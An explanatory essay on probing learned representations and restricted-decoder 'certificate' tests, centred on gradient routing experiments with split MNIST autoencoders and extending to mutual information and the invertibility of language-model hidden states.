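# Testing whether information is recoverable from part of a learned representation

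## Representations, parts of representations, and the decoders that read them

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, on the way to its output. Nobody assigns particular numbers to particular facts, such as the colour of a car or the age of a writer, so researchers have to test whether a representation carries a given fact. They usually train a second model to predict the fact from the representation alone. Often they want to know whether a specific part of the representation carries the information, for example whether it is in the first 16 of 32 numbers or only in the last 16.

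Some people test what can be recovered from a representation because they designed a network to put certain information in one place and want to check that it did. For example, in *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues tried to keep information about the handwritten digits 0 to 4 out of one half of a representation. Others care about privacy. A hospital that shares representations of brain scans instead of the scans themselves, for instance, needs to know how much they reveal about patients. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), an off-the-shelf classifier recovered the subject's sex from such representations with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on men and on women) of 0.68 to 0.95, depending on the network and the dataset. Random guessing would give 0.5, and none of the five networks had been trained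 to tell men from women.

Some researchers simply want to know what information a network holds and where. In *Probing Graph Representations*, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023) took networks that predict properties of molecules and looked in their inner layers for information such as the number of carbon atoms or the presence of certain rings.

### Encoders, decoders and loss

The network, or its first several layers, is the encoder. It turns an input x into a representation z. Suppose that an encoder receives a picture of a handwritten digit and produces four numbers:

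z = (2, 1, 0, 3)

Real representations are longer (Cloud and colleagues used 32 numbers for their digits), but four are enough for the definitions.

A decoder takes z and estimates either the whole input or one fact about it. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the output matches the input. Training adjusts the weights, the network's internal settings, to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far an output is from what it should have been. For pictures, a common choice is the squared loss, which is the sum of the squared differences between each original pixel and its reconstruction. MIT's *Autoencoders* (2024), a chapter of course notes, points out that an encoder with as many outputs as the picture has pixels could just copy the picture. Designers therefore make z much shorter than x, which forces the encoder to compress.

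After training, researchers can freeze the encoder, which means keeping its weights fixed. This matters for any test of what z contains, because if the encoder could still change while a new decoder learned to read z, the encoder might add to z the information that the test is meant to detect.

### Two kinds of part

The simplest part of a representation is a block of coordinates. In the example, the first two numbers, (2, 1), are one block, and the last two, (0, 3), are the other. A decoder restricted to the first block does not receive the 0 or the 3 as input.

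The other kind of part is the projection of z onto a linear subspace, written Pz. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin, and P is the matrix that leaves every vector in the subspace alone and flattens everything perpendicular to it to zero. Take the line that runs in the direction (1, 1, 0, 0). Projecting the example onto it gives

Pz = (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0)

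Pz determines only the sum of the first two numbers of z, which is 3. It does not preserve their difference or the last two numbers, so (3, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 5, 5) have the same projection. Suppose the encoder stores the digit's slant in the difference between the first two numbers. A decoder given the first block can then read the slant, but a decoder given Pz cannot unless the sum also varies with the slant.

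A block is a special case of a projection, in which P keeps some coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The two still deserve separate names because engineers usually pick a block in advance, as the place where some information should go, while researchers more often find a subspace afterwards by searching. Akhondzadeh and colleagues took molecules that contain an amide group (a common chemical building block), deleted the group, and compared the representations before and after. A single direction, which need not line up with any individual coordinate, was enough to separate the molecules with the group from those without.

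### Probes

A probe is a model trained on a frozen representation to predict a stated property. Researchers collect inputs for which they know the property, run them through the encoder, and store each resulting vector with the property's known value. They train the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest, the held-out data. The split is necessary because a flexible enough probe can memorise the answers to its training examples, and its score on those examples would then be no evidence about z.

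Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each coordinate by a weight, add up the results and add a constant. If the encoder stores each degree of slant as a difference of 0.1 between the first two coordinates, a linear probe can recover the slant by computing ten times the first coordinate minus ten times the second. A difference of 1 then gives a slant of 10 degrees.

A score means little without a baseline. The natural baseline is the best constant guess, made without looking at z. Under squared loss, this is the average. For three digits with slants of 0, 10 and 20 degrees, always answering 10 gives a mean loss of (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67, and a probe has to get clearly below that on held-out data to have extracted anything. For a yes-or-no property scored by accuracy, the best constant guess is the more common answer. If 90% of the answers are yes, a probe that is right 90%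 of the time does no better than always answering yes.

According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, the earliest work of this kind dates from 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, brought linear probes to image networks and compared them to thermometers, which can measure temperature in many places without disturbing what they measure. They also considered both kinds of part, because the early layers of one image classifier produced a few million numbers per picture, too many for a convenient probe. They fitted probes to a random subset of the coordinates. They could also have learned a projection to fewer dimensions, but they doubted this was a good option because the projection matrix would itself take up a lot of storage.

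A successful probe can show that information is in z, but not that training put it there. In one of their experiments with a small network for handwritten digits, a linear probe on the raw pixels had an error rate of about 8%. When the images were first passed through the network's untrained layers, which had random weights, the error rate fell to about 2%.

### Recoverable, easy to read, used

Whether part of a representation contains some information can mean at least three things: whether some decoder, however complex, can recover the information, whether a simple decoder can recover it, or whether the network itself uses it. These questions can have different answers, and much confusion comes from treating the answer to one as the answer to another.

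Recoverable information can be very hard to read. Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, and trained each probe to predict the category of the picture. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error then fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last layer measured. The pixels contain all the information the network receives about the picture, and each later layer can only keep or lose it, so the error fell because the layers rearranged the information into a form that a linear probe can use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain text does, but extracting it without the key would take an enormous amount of work.

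How easily information can be read therefore always depends on the reader. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with the retina in *Use and usability*, a review that spans neuroscience, philosophy and computer science. The signals leaving the eye contain an object's identity in a form that a simple decoder could pick out only after much more processing, though the rest of the brain is evidently able to extract it.

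Whether a network uses information is a separate question from whether a probe can recover it, and answering it requires an intervention that changes the information inside the network to see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, ran this test on a vision network that counts black shapes on a grid. The network keeps one vector for each patch of the image, plus a summary vector from which it makes its prediction. In the final layers, linear probes read the total count from the vectors of the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but the prediction stayed the same when Huang and Chang replaced those vectors with vectors from an image with a different count. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, yet swapping in a single object's vector could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang suggest that by the final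 layers the network has stopped moving the count from the patches to the summary, though they call this explanation preliminary. The experiment covers only one network and very artificial images, but it is enough to show that probes can recover information well where the network does not use it and poorly where it does.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that earlier probing studies tempted researchers to conclude that a network uses information because a probe can recover it. Tests for missing information can lead to a different mistake, concluding that information is absent because it is hard to decode. This matters for privacy. Anyone who obtains the vectors can train any decoder on them, so a patient's sex may still be recoverable even if the network ignores it or a linear probe cannot find it.

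### Why absence is harder to show than presence

Let b be the loss of the best constant guess about some property. The property is recoverable from a part of the representation if some decoder that sees only that part has an expected loss below b. It is unrecoverable if every such decoder has an expected loss of at least b. A single decoder that beats the baseline on held-out data, by more than chance would explain, is enough to show that the property is recoverable, even if many others fail. Showing that it is unrecoverable would require ruling out every possible decoder, and an experiment can test only a few.

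Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, list three possible explanations for a failed probe: the representation lacks the signal, the probe is too weak to extract it, or the sample is too small for the effect to show. Only the first means the signal is absent, but the failure looks much the same in all three cases.

They also describe a case in which every decoder fails even though the representation contains some information. Let M be a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the representation be M². The representation determines the size of M but not its sign. If a decoder has to predict M under squared loss, its best answer is always 0, however much computing power it has, because the positive and negative values are equally likely. Since 0 is also the best constant guess, the expected loss is 1 with or without the representation.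 Yet a decoder that had to predict only the size of M could do so exactly. So even a proof that covers all decoders applies only to the property being predicted and the loss used to score it.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to capture a tweet's sentiment while hiding its author's race, using dialect as a proxy for race. Alongside it they trained an adversary, a classifier trained to predict race from the representation, and they trained the encoder to make the adversary fail. The data had equal numbers of tweets from each group, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the adversary reached 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its representations, with the same architecture and data as the adversary. The new classifier reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that hadn't been used to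 train the encoder.

These figures are modest, and a classifier had reached 64.5% without the adversary, so the procedure had removed some of the information. But anyone who had stopped at 49.0% would have concluded that all of it was gone. The adversary was not too simple a model, since a fresh classifier of the same design succeeded. It probably failed because it was trained against an encoder that kept changing, while the fresh classifier was trained on a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg call an attribute "leaked" if they can train a classifier to predict it better than chance and "guarded" if they cannot. The second is hard to establish, because one classifier's failure does not show that others would fail.

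Researchers have interpreted failed probes with varying degrees of caution. Belinkov quotes one early study in which low accuracy "suggests" that the information is not represented, and another that allows that the information may be encoded in a way that is not useful. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes a middle position, treating the failure of all attempted probes as strong evidence of absence that further work could overturn. That seems right, but the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the attempts were, which can range from one linear classifier to months of determined search.

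## The restricted decoder test and its main example, a split autoencoder

Engineers often design a representation so that each part holds one kind of information, but the design does not always work. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes a model of handwritten digits with one block of numbers for content and another for style. In one version, a probe could recover the digit's identity from the style block, and the model's own decoder used that information. Given the content block of one image and the style block of another, the decoder drew the digit from the image that supplied the style block 96.5% of the time.

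Anyone who relies on a split like this has to test it. The most direct way is to train a decoder on one part alone and see what it can recover.

### The test in steps

A typical restricted decoder test goes as follows:

1. Train an encoder and freeze it.
2. Choose a part of the representation, and the information that should be missing from it.
3. Train a new decoder that sees only this part. Use the full data, meaning all the examples, including those whose information should be missing.
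4. Train a full decoder, which sees the whole representation, on the same task.
5. Score both decoders on held-out data and compare them with the best constant guess. Score the examples whose information should be missing separately from the others.

If the restricted decoder clearly beats the constant guess on the examples whose information should be missing from the part, the part does contain that information. If the restricted decoder fails where the full decoder succeeds, researchers usually conclude that the information is elsewhere in the representation.

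Versions of this test appear under many names. *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder* (2025) applies it to a representation with three blocks. The researchers train a model on each block to predict the quantities that generated the data, then score its predictions on test data by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They expect more informative blocks to score higher, but they treat R² only as a proxy for the amount of information.

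The test includes a full decoder because a restricted decoder can fail for reasons unrelated to where the information is. In *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026), linear probes could not read phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from any of the tested subspaces or from the whole representation, so the subspace failures are not evidence about where the phoneme information is. The study also compared its subspaces with 20 random partitions of the same dimensions, which gives an idea of how much separation to expect by chance.

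Scoring the other examples matters too, because an empty part passes any test for missing information. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) looked for a subspace of a speech network that held information about who was speaking, and measured how much of that information leaked into the remaining dimensions. When the subspace was allowed to grow to all 768 dimensions, the leakage score was perfect because no dimensions remained. Some studies also run a positive control, a case where the information is known to be present, as *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) does for its probes of a robot-control model.

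### Gradient routing

The best-known example of the test for a deliberately split representation comes from Cloud and colleagues, who call the restricted decoder a "certificate". They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct all ten digits while keeping 0 to 4 in the top half of its encoding and 5 to 9 in the bottom half. They did this with gradient routing, a training method they developed and also used to remove abilities from language models.

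The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. The encoder had three layers, which turned each image's 784 pixels into 2,048 numbers, then 512, then 32. The decoder had the same sizes in reverse.

Networks like this normally learn by backpropagation. After each batch of images, backpropagation works backwards from the loss to calculate how much the loss would change if each number inside the network changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradient, and training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient by a mask at chosen points in the network. A 1 in the mask lets the gradient through and a 0 blocks it. Different examples can have different masks, so the engineer can choose which parts of the network each example updates.

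In the digit experiment, the masks act on the 32 numbers that the encoder produces. For a picture of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, the mask is 1 for the top 16 numbers and 0 for the bottom 16. For the other five digits it is the other way round. If m is the mask and z is the encoding, the encoder's output becomes

z′ = m · z + (1 − m) · stop(z)

Here stop is an operation, usually called a stop-gradient, that leaves a value unchanged but passes no gradient back through it. Since m and 1 − m add up to 1, z′ has the same value as z, so the decoder still receives all 32 numbers for every digit. The operation changes only the gradients used in training.

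Suppose the earlier encoding z = (2, 1, 0, 3) came from a picture of a 3, so the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the gradient at the encoding is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.4). Ordinary training would lower the first and third numbers for this picture and raise the second and fourth. After masking, the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0, 0), so this picture no longer pushes the encoder to change the last two numbers, even though changing them would have improved the reconstruction.

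This is far from enough to keep information about 3s out of the bottom half. The masks apply only at the encoder's output, and both halves depend on the same earlier layers. Training on a 3 updates those layers through the top half, which also changes what the bottom half encodes. With routing, training doesn't reward storing 3s in the bottom half, but information about them can still end up there as a side effect.

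### The two penalties

Cloud and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the loss:

loss = reconstruction error + 0.003 × L1 penalty + 0.1 × correlation penalty

The reconstruction error is the average absolute difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the encoding, averaged over the images. For the encoding (2, 1, 0, 3), the sum is 6. The penalty pushes every number towards zero unless a larger value reduces the reconstruction error enough to outweigh the increase in the penalty.

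The masks apply only to the gradient of the reconstruction error, which is probably why routing and the L1 penalty work so well together. For a picture of a 3, the penalty still pushes the bottom half towards zero, but the reconstruction error no longer counteracts it. For a picture of an 8, both act on the bottom half, so it can keep whatever is useful for drawing the 8.

The correlation penalty discourages the two halves from varying together. It covers all 256 pairs of one number from the top half and one from the bottom half. The published formula multiplies the absolute values of the two numbers' distances from their averages, so a pair adds a lot to the penalty if both numbers tend to be far from their averages on the same images, in either direction. The penalty helped but was not essential.

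### What the certificate could reconstruct

The certificate had three layers, like the ordinary decoder, but read only the 16 numbers in the bottom half. Cloud and colleagues trained it to reconstruct all ten digits and blocked its gradients from reaching the encoder, which protects the encoding from the test much as freezing would. They then repeated the experiment with different parts of the method removed. These are the certificate's average reconstruction errors over 20 runs:

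| How the encoder learned | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and both penalties (the main experiment) | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing and both penalties, with a separate decoder for each group of digits | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Routing and the L1 penalty only | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Routing for 5–9 only, with a stronger L1 penalty on the bottom half | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Routing, no penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
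| Routing, no penalties, with a separate decoder for each group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| No routing, both penalties | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| No routing, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Pictures of 5–9 only, with a weaker L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Pictures of 5–9 only, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With ordinary training, the bottom half could reconstruct any digit with an error of 0.08 or 0.09. With routing and both penalties, the error on 5 to 9 was still 0.08, but the error on 0 to 4 was four times as high. The full decoder could still reconstruct all ten digits well, while the certificate produced nearly the same image for every 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. In 90% of the runs, the error on 0 to 4 was between 0.31 and 0.33.

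The penalties alone make the bottom half somewhat worse for all ten digits. The error rises to 0.13 for both groups, so the encoding is not split.

Some of the results are harder to classify. When Cloud and colleagues let all ten digits train the bottom half, and made the L1 penalty on that half about seven times stronger, the certificate's error was 0.23 on digits 0 to 4 and 0.13 on 5 to 9. They count this as a successful split in a harder setting, and the error on 0 to 4 was much higher. But 0.23 is also well below the earlier 0.32, which suggests that the bottom half still held a fair amount of information about those digits. Cloud and colleagues do not report the error of a constant guess, so a reader can see that 0.32 is much worse than 0.08 but not how close it is to the error with no information at all.

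### Why the decoder needs the full data

Leaving a digit out of an encoder's training data does not necessarily keep it out of the encoding. Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder only on pictures of 5 to 9, without routing or penalties. They then trained a certificate on all ten digits, and it reconstructed 0 to 4 from the bottom half of the encoding with an error of 0.08, the same error as for 5 to 9.

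An encoder that can encode a 9 has to respond to loops and straight strokes, and it responds to the same shapes in a 0 or a 4, even if those images were not in its training data. Alain and Bengio's experiment with an untrained network showed that even layers with random weights can preserve a good deal of information about an image.

The certificate decoder needs to be trained on the digits that are supposed to be missing from the encoding. If Cloud and colleagues had trained it only on 5 to 9 and then used it to reconstruct a 3, a poor reconstruction could have meant either that the encoding had no information about the 3 or that the decoder had never learned to draw one. Training on the full data rules out the second explanation. It also makes the test better reflect what a determined adversary could do, since they could collect pictures of 3s and train a decoder on them.

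Leaving examples out of the training data can produce a specialised encoding of MNIST, but only if something also pushes the encoder to discard whatever it doesn't need. When Cloud and colleagues trained on the digits 5 to 9 with an L1 penalty at a third of its usual weight, the certificate's errors were 0.27 on 0 to 4 and 0.11 on 5 to 9, a clear split without routing. In a forum post about the work, they say that nobody can produce such an encoding "merely by filtering the training data". This result is consistent with that claim because the run used the L1 penalty as well as filtering.

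### A certificate that failed on everything

With routing but no penalties, the certificate's error was 0.32 on both 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. This is the oddest result in the table, because the digits 5 to 9 had trained the bottom half and were supposed to be encoded there. The error on 0 to 4 was the same as in the main experiment, so anyone looking only at that number would have thought the split had succeeded.

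The result has at least two possible explanations. The encoder may have happened to store all ten digits in the top half and leave the bottom half nearly empty, since nothing prevented this. Or the bottom half may have contained plenty of information that the certificate failed to learn to decode, for example because the numbers had become very large without a penalty to limit them. Cloud and colleagues cite the result as evidence that splitting requires penalties, but do not say which of these happened.

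The failure with the shared decoder is more puzzling given the result with separate decoders. In that version, one decoder was trained on digits 0 to 4 and another on 5 to 9, again with routing and no penalties, and the certificate reconstructed both groups, with errors of 0.09 and 0.08. So a certificate of this design can recover information from an encoding trained without penalties, and routing by itself can leave all the information about 0 to 4 in the wrong half. Neither fact explains what went wrong with the shared decoder. Checking whether the 16 numbers varied between images would have been an easy way to find out, as would training a few more certificates with different settings.

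The result also suggests what the missing baseline might be. If that certificate learned nothing and drew the same picture for every image, then a constant guess scores about 0.32, and the certificate in the main experiment did no better than a constant guess on 0 to 4. That would support the main result, but it depends on an untested explanation of why another experiment failed.

### From digits to photographs

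To see whether the method works beyond MNIST, Cloud and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The task this time was to classify each picture instead of reconstructing it. The encoder was the convolutional layers of a 34-layer image network, which produce a stack of feature maps called channels. They routed 50 of the categories to one half of the channels and the other 50 to the other half, added an L1 penalty, and trained one certificate on each half.

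The encoding split clearly, but the classifier's accuracy on held-out photographs was significantly lower than that of a network with neither routing nor a penalty. Quick checks suggested that routing caused both effects and that the penalty only sharpened the split.

The loss of accuracy complicates the test. If the full classifier has become worse, some information that ordinary training would have made easy to read is now hard to read even from the whole encoding. A certificate may then fail on one half partly because of this general loss, and not only because the information moved to the other half.

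The certificates were also much simpler than those for MNIST. Each one averaged its channels over the picture and applied a single linear layer, as the full classifier did. Failure of such a simple decoder is weaker evidence of absence than failure of a three-layer network, because a more flexible decoder might use combinations of features that a linear layer cannot. The experiment shows that the categories became hard to decode by the classifier's own method. That may be enough for someone who wants to control the network's behavior, but someone worried about an attacker would want stronger certificates.

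Cloud and colleagues also managed to split the encoding at middle layers of the network, but only after adding a convolutional layer at the start of each decoder. The method's success therefore depended on the decoders as well as the encoder.

### How much the clean split depended on the setup

Cloud and colleagues report that the clean split of MNIST required a heavy L1 penalty and depended on choices such as not adding rotated copies of the images to the training data. Under a wide range of other settings, the certificate still had a higher error on 0 to 4 than on 5 to 9, but the difference between its reconstructions of the two groups was less striking. The same was true of most other ways of dividing the ten digits into two groups. They also split the encoding into ten parts, one for each digit.

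Cloud and colleagues explain the difficulty in a comment under the forum post. A 3 looks a lot like an 8, and pictures of different objects share features such as edges, so a network tends to learn features that are useful for many categories. They call asking for separate features "highly unnatural". In the same comment, they say that strong regularisation (their term for penalties like these) is needed for CIFAR as well as MNIST, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that the penalty on CIFAR only sharpened the split.

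The bottom half has to contain the curves of an 8 but nothing about a 3, even though a 3 is made of almost the same curves. The encoder therefore has to distinguish the two digits in its earlier layers and then switch the bottom half off when the picture is a 3, because learning the right shapes isn't enough to separate them.

*Creating Interpretable Latent Spaces with Gradient Routing* describes a later version with weaker penalties, built by one of the developers of gradient routing. It was a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the encoding and has a built-in penalty on encodings that stray too far from a standard distribution. It needed no other penalty. The encoding had only ten numbers, one assigned to each digit, and images of a digit could train only that digit's number. The largest of the ten numbers identified the digit 92.58% of the time, although the loss did not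 use the labels. The developer had to train the model a few times to get one good enough for a demonstration, and the reconstructions were poor.

A reader of the post objected that this was close to a tautology, because the developer had used the labels to decide where the gradients would go and then found the labels there. The developer fairly replied that blocking some gradients did not guarantee the result. However, the 92.58% figure doesn't measure whether information is absent. It shows that the number for 3s tends to be the largest when the picture is a 3, but the other nine numbers could still contain enough to identify the 3 or even draw it. Testing this would require training a decoder on those nine numbers alone.

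### What a blank half can still reveal

In the main MNIST experiment, the certificate produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is good evidence that it could not distinguish a 2 from a 4. But the bottom half may still reveal that the digit is not between 5 and 9.

Suppose the encoder sets all 16 numbers to zero for digits 0 to 4, and sets at least one of them to a nonzero value for digits 5 to 9. The L1 penalty encourages this. A classifier given 16 zeros can then rule out digits 5 to 9. If all ten digits are equally common, it can guess the digit correctly one time in five instead of one time in ten. It can also determine whether the digit is below 5 without error.

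The reconstruction error would hardly reflect this leak. If the certificate can use only the fact that the digit is below 5, it can do little better than output a blurry blend of five digits, which is not much closer to the original than a blend of all ten. To detect the leak, researchers would have to train a classifier to predict the digit's group from the bottom half.

Whether the leak matters depends on what the split is for. Someone who only wants to stop others from redrawing a particular 3 can ignore it. But it would matter if a hospital routed everything about patients with a certain disease to the top half of a representation and shared only the bottom half with other institutions. Nobody could reconstruct those patients' scans from the shared half, but anyone who had it could identify every patient with the disease, because their entries would be all zeros.

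### Eliminated, or hard to extract

Cloud and colleagues describe the result in several ways, some much stronger than others. In the main text, they write that the near-constant pictures suggest they have "eliminated most information relevant to digits 0-4". In the caption under the pictures, they omit "most" and refer to "the absence of information about those digits" from the bottom half. In an appendix, they write that the bottom half "did not admit any learned decoding for digits 0–4", and use it as an analogy for an encoding from which no further processing could recover an ability.

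In the forum post, Cloud and colleagues write more cautiously that a certificate's failure shows that the information is "not easily extractible" from its half of the encoding. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, put the aim more boldly in an October 2024 talk about their work on language models. Turner said the hope is that after researchers localise an ability and delete that part of the network, "the information is just gone".

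The forum wording fits the evidence best. A three-layer network trained on the full data is a serious attempt at decoding 16 numbers, and its failure shows that an ordinary decoder of that kind, trained in the ordinary way, does not recover the digits. Nobody measured how much information was lost, so the experiment does not establish that most of it has gone. Nor does it establish the appendix's claim about every learnable decoder, since it tried only one design.

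### From failure to absence

The stronger claims could still be true, but they need an argument that goes beyond the certificate's loss. Nobody in the sources above sets it out in full, but it needs roughly four premises:

1. If no decoder in a stated family can read some information from a part of a representation, that information counts as absent from the part.
2. The family of decoders and the objective used to train them are adequate for the purpose.
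3. The decoder in the experiment failed because no decoder in the family could have succeeded, and the failure is not an artefact of the training or the sample.
4. Information that is absent from the part, but that a full decoder can read from the whole, lies in the rest of the representation.

If these premises hold, the restricted decoder's failure and the full decoder's success imply that the information is in the rest of the representation and not in the part.

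The first premise is in effect a choice about what "absent" should mean. It is hard to dispute if the family contains every possible decoder, but no experiment can cover that family. An experiment could realistically cover a family of only three-layer networks of a certain size, but a reader may reasonably object that information those networks can't recover is still there. The forum wording avoids this problem because it doesn't include the claim that the information is absent.

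Whether the decoders and their objective are adequate depends on who might want the information and why. For MNIST, the certificate had the same depth as the decoder for the whole encoding, which seems a sensible minimum. But it was trained to reproduce pixels, which is a poor test of whether the bottom half reveals a digit's group.

The certificate that failed on all ten digits is a problem for the third premise, because its failure on 0 to 4 looked exactly like the failure in the main experiment. The low error on 5 to 9 in the main experiment is reassuring because it shows that the certificate could learn something from the bottom half, but it does not prove that the certificate would have found weaker or more awkwardly stored information about 0 to 4. A changing encoder is another problem, as in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. Blocking the certificate's gradients keeps it from altering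 the encoder, but the encoder can still change for other reasons. A certificate therefore needs to keep training after the encoder has stopped, or researchers need to train a new one at that point.

The last premise is what allows the inference from information being absent from the bottom half to its being present in the top half. Cloud and colleagues rely on it when they write that a certificate's failure, together with the decoder's success, "certifies" that features have moved to the top half. But the full decoder receives both halves at once, and may be able to read something from the combination that neither half reveals alone. So even if the full decoder can draw a 3 and the bottom half alone reveals nothing about it, the top half may not contain everything needed to draw it. A certificate trained on the top half would test this directly. If it can reconstruct 0 to 4 as well as the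 full decoder does, the top half contains the information.

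## What it means for information to be present

The argument that a failed decoder shows missing information assumes that information is absent from part of a representation if no decoder in a stated family can read it there. Whether that is reasonable depends on what "information" means. Claude Shannon's 1948 theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, and information in this sense is very hard to remove. A newer definition counts only what a limited observer could use, which is closer to what a decoder experiment measures.

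### Mutual information

Shannon's measure starts from uncertainty. Let Y be a property, such as which digit a picture shows, and let p(y) be the probability that Y takes the value y. The entropy of Y is the average of −log₂ p(y), measured in bits:

H(Y) = E[−log₂ p(Y)]

Ten equally common digits have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. H(Y|Z) is the average entropy that remains once an observer knows Z, which here is the part of the representation under test. The mutual information is the difference:

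I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Suppose Z, one half of a digit's encoding, reveals only whether the digit Y is below 5. If all ten digits are equally likely, knowing Z reduces the entropy of Y from 3.32 bits to 2.32 bits, so the mutual information between Z and Y is 1 bit. Mutual information is zero only if Z and Y are independent, meaning that knowing Z never changes the probability of any value of Y.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the purpose of a probe is to estimate mutual information. If a probe outputs probabilities, its expected log loss (the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer) cannot be lower than H(Y|Z). Subtracting that loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe is the one with the lowest loss, however complicated it is. For English,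 they estimated the entropy of a word's part of speech at 3.61 bits. Their best probe on the vectors from BERT, a language model, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least about 3.4 bits of information about the part of speech.

A probe's performance gives a lower bound on mutual information, but no upper bound. If the probe predicts no better than a baseline that ignores the representation, we learn only that the mutual information is at least zero, which is always true, so a failed probe doesn't rule out high mutual information.

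The data processing inequality does give an upper limit. For any function f,

I(f(Z);Y) ≤ I(Z;Y)

Computation can lose information about Y but cannot add any. Part of a representation can't contain more information about Y than the whole, and the whole can't contain more than the input. If f is reversible, it loses nothing, because an observer can undo it and get Z back. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors. If so, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, whatever BERT has learned. They conclude that, by their own definition, searching for syntax in the vectors is "nonsensical".

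### One number can hold two others

It may seem that a part with few dimensions must leave something out. In Shannon's sense it need not. Take two numbers between 0 and 1,

a = 0.2718 and b = 0.9463

and alternate their decimal digits:

c = 0.29741683

The digits of c in odd positions give back a, and those in even positions give back b. The method also works for infinitely long decimals if we fix one way to write numbers such as 0.5, which can also be written 0.4999… Repeating the method packs 32 numbers into one, so a single coordinate could contain all the information in a 32-number encoding.

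A linear probe on c would miss almost all of b, even though c contains b in full and a program can recover it exactly by picking out every second digit. If a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear probe explains 98% of the variance in a, because c and a have the same first digit, but only 1% of the variance in b.

The trick needs many digits. Rounding c to two decimal places leaves only the first digit of each number, and a little noise does similar damage. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, which limits how much a vector can hold. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, work out the limit for text, which language models process in tokens (words or pieces of words). A vector of d numbers with b bits each holds at most d × b bits, and a token from a vocabulary of size N carries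 at most log₂ N bits, so

number of tokens ≤ d × b / log₂ N

With 2,048 numbers of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the limit is about 1,931 tokens.

Kuratov and colleagues then tested how much of this space a language model could use in practice. They froze a model and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it with at least 99% of the tokens correct. A model with 2,048-number vectors reproduced 512 tokens, about a quarter of the limit, and a larger model reproduced 1,568. Part of each text came from the model's ability to guess the next word. With random words, which it can't guess, the larger model reproduced only 792 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) reports that the frozen model reading the vector limits how much text fits.

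A single 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, enough to give each of the 60,000 MNIST training images its own. Half of Cloud and colleagues' encoding contains 16 numbers, far more than are needed to identify a training image, so the half's small size is no evidence that it leaves anything out.

### Language models and their inputs

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved for decoder-only transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, what Pimentel and colleagues had assumed for BERT. Such a network computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token of its input text, or prompt. Suppose a developer draws the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution and trains the network for any finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, no two different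 prompts up to a fixed maximum length have the same hidden state at their last token, which means the map from prompts to these hidden states is injective.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the weights. Because the network consists of very smooth operations, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set. Training can't move them there either, because a gradient descent step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it to zero volume.

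The last hidden state therefore contains the entire prompt in Shannon's sense, including anything the prompt reveals about its topic or its writer. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". Their theorem concerns the whole vector, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a single coordinate, since it only requires that, for any two prompts, some setting of the weights produces different values in that coordinate. If so, each block of a split vector would still contain the entire prompt.

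The theorem doesn't cover Cloud and colleagues' digit encoder. The encoder processes images, and its layers turn every negative number into zero, so it can give many different images exactly the same values. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that half of its encoding is independent of some digits.

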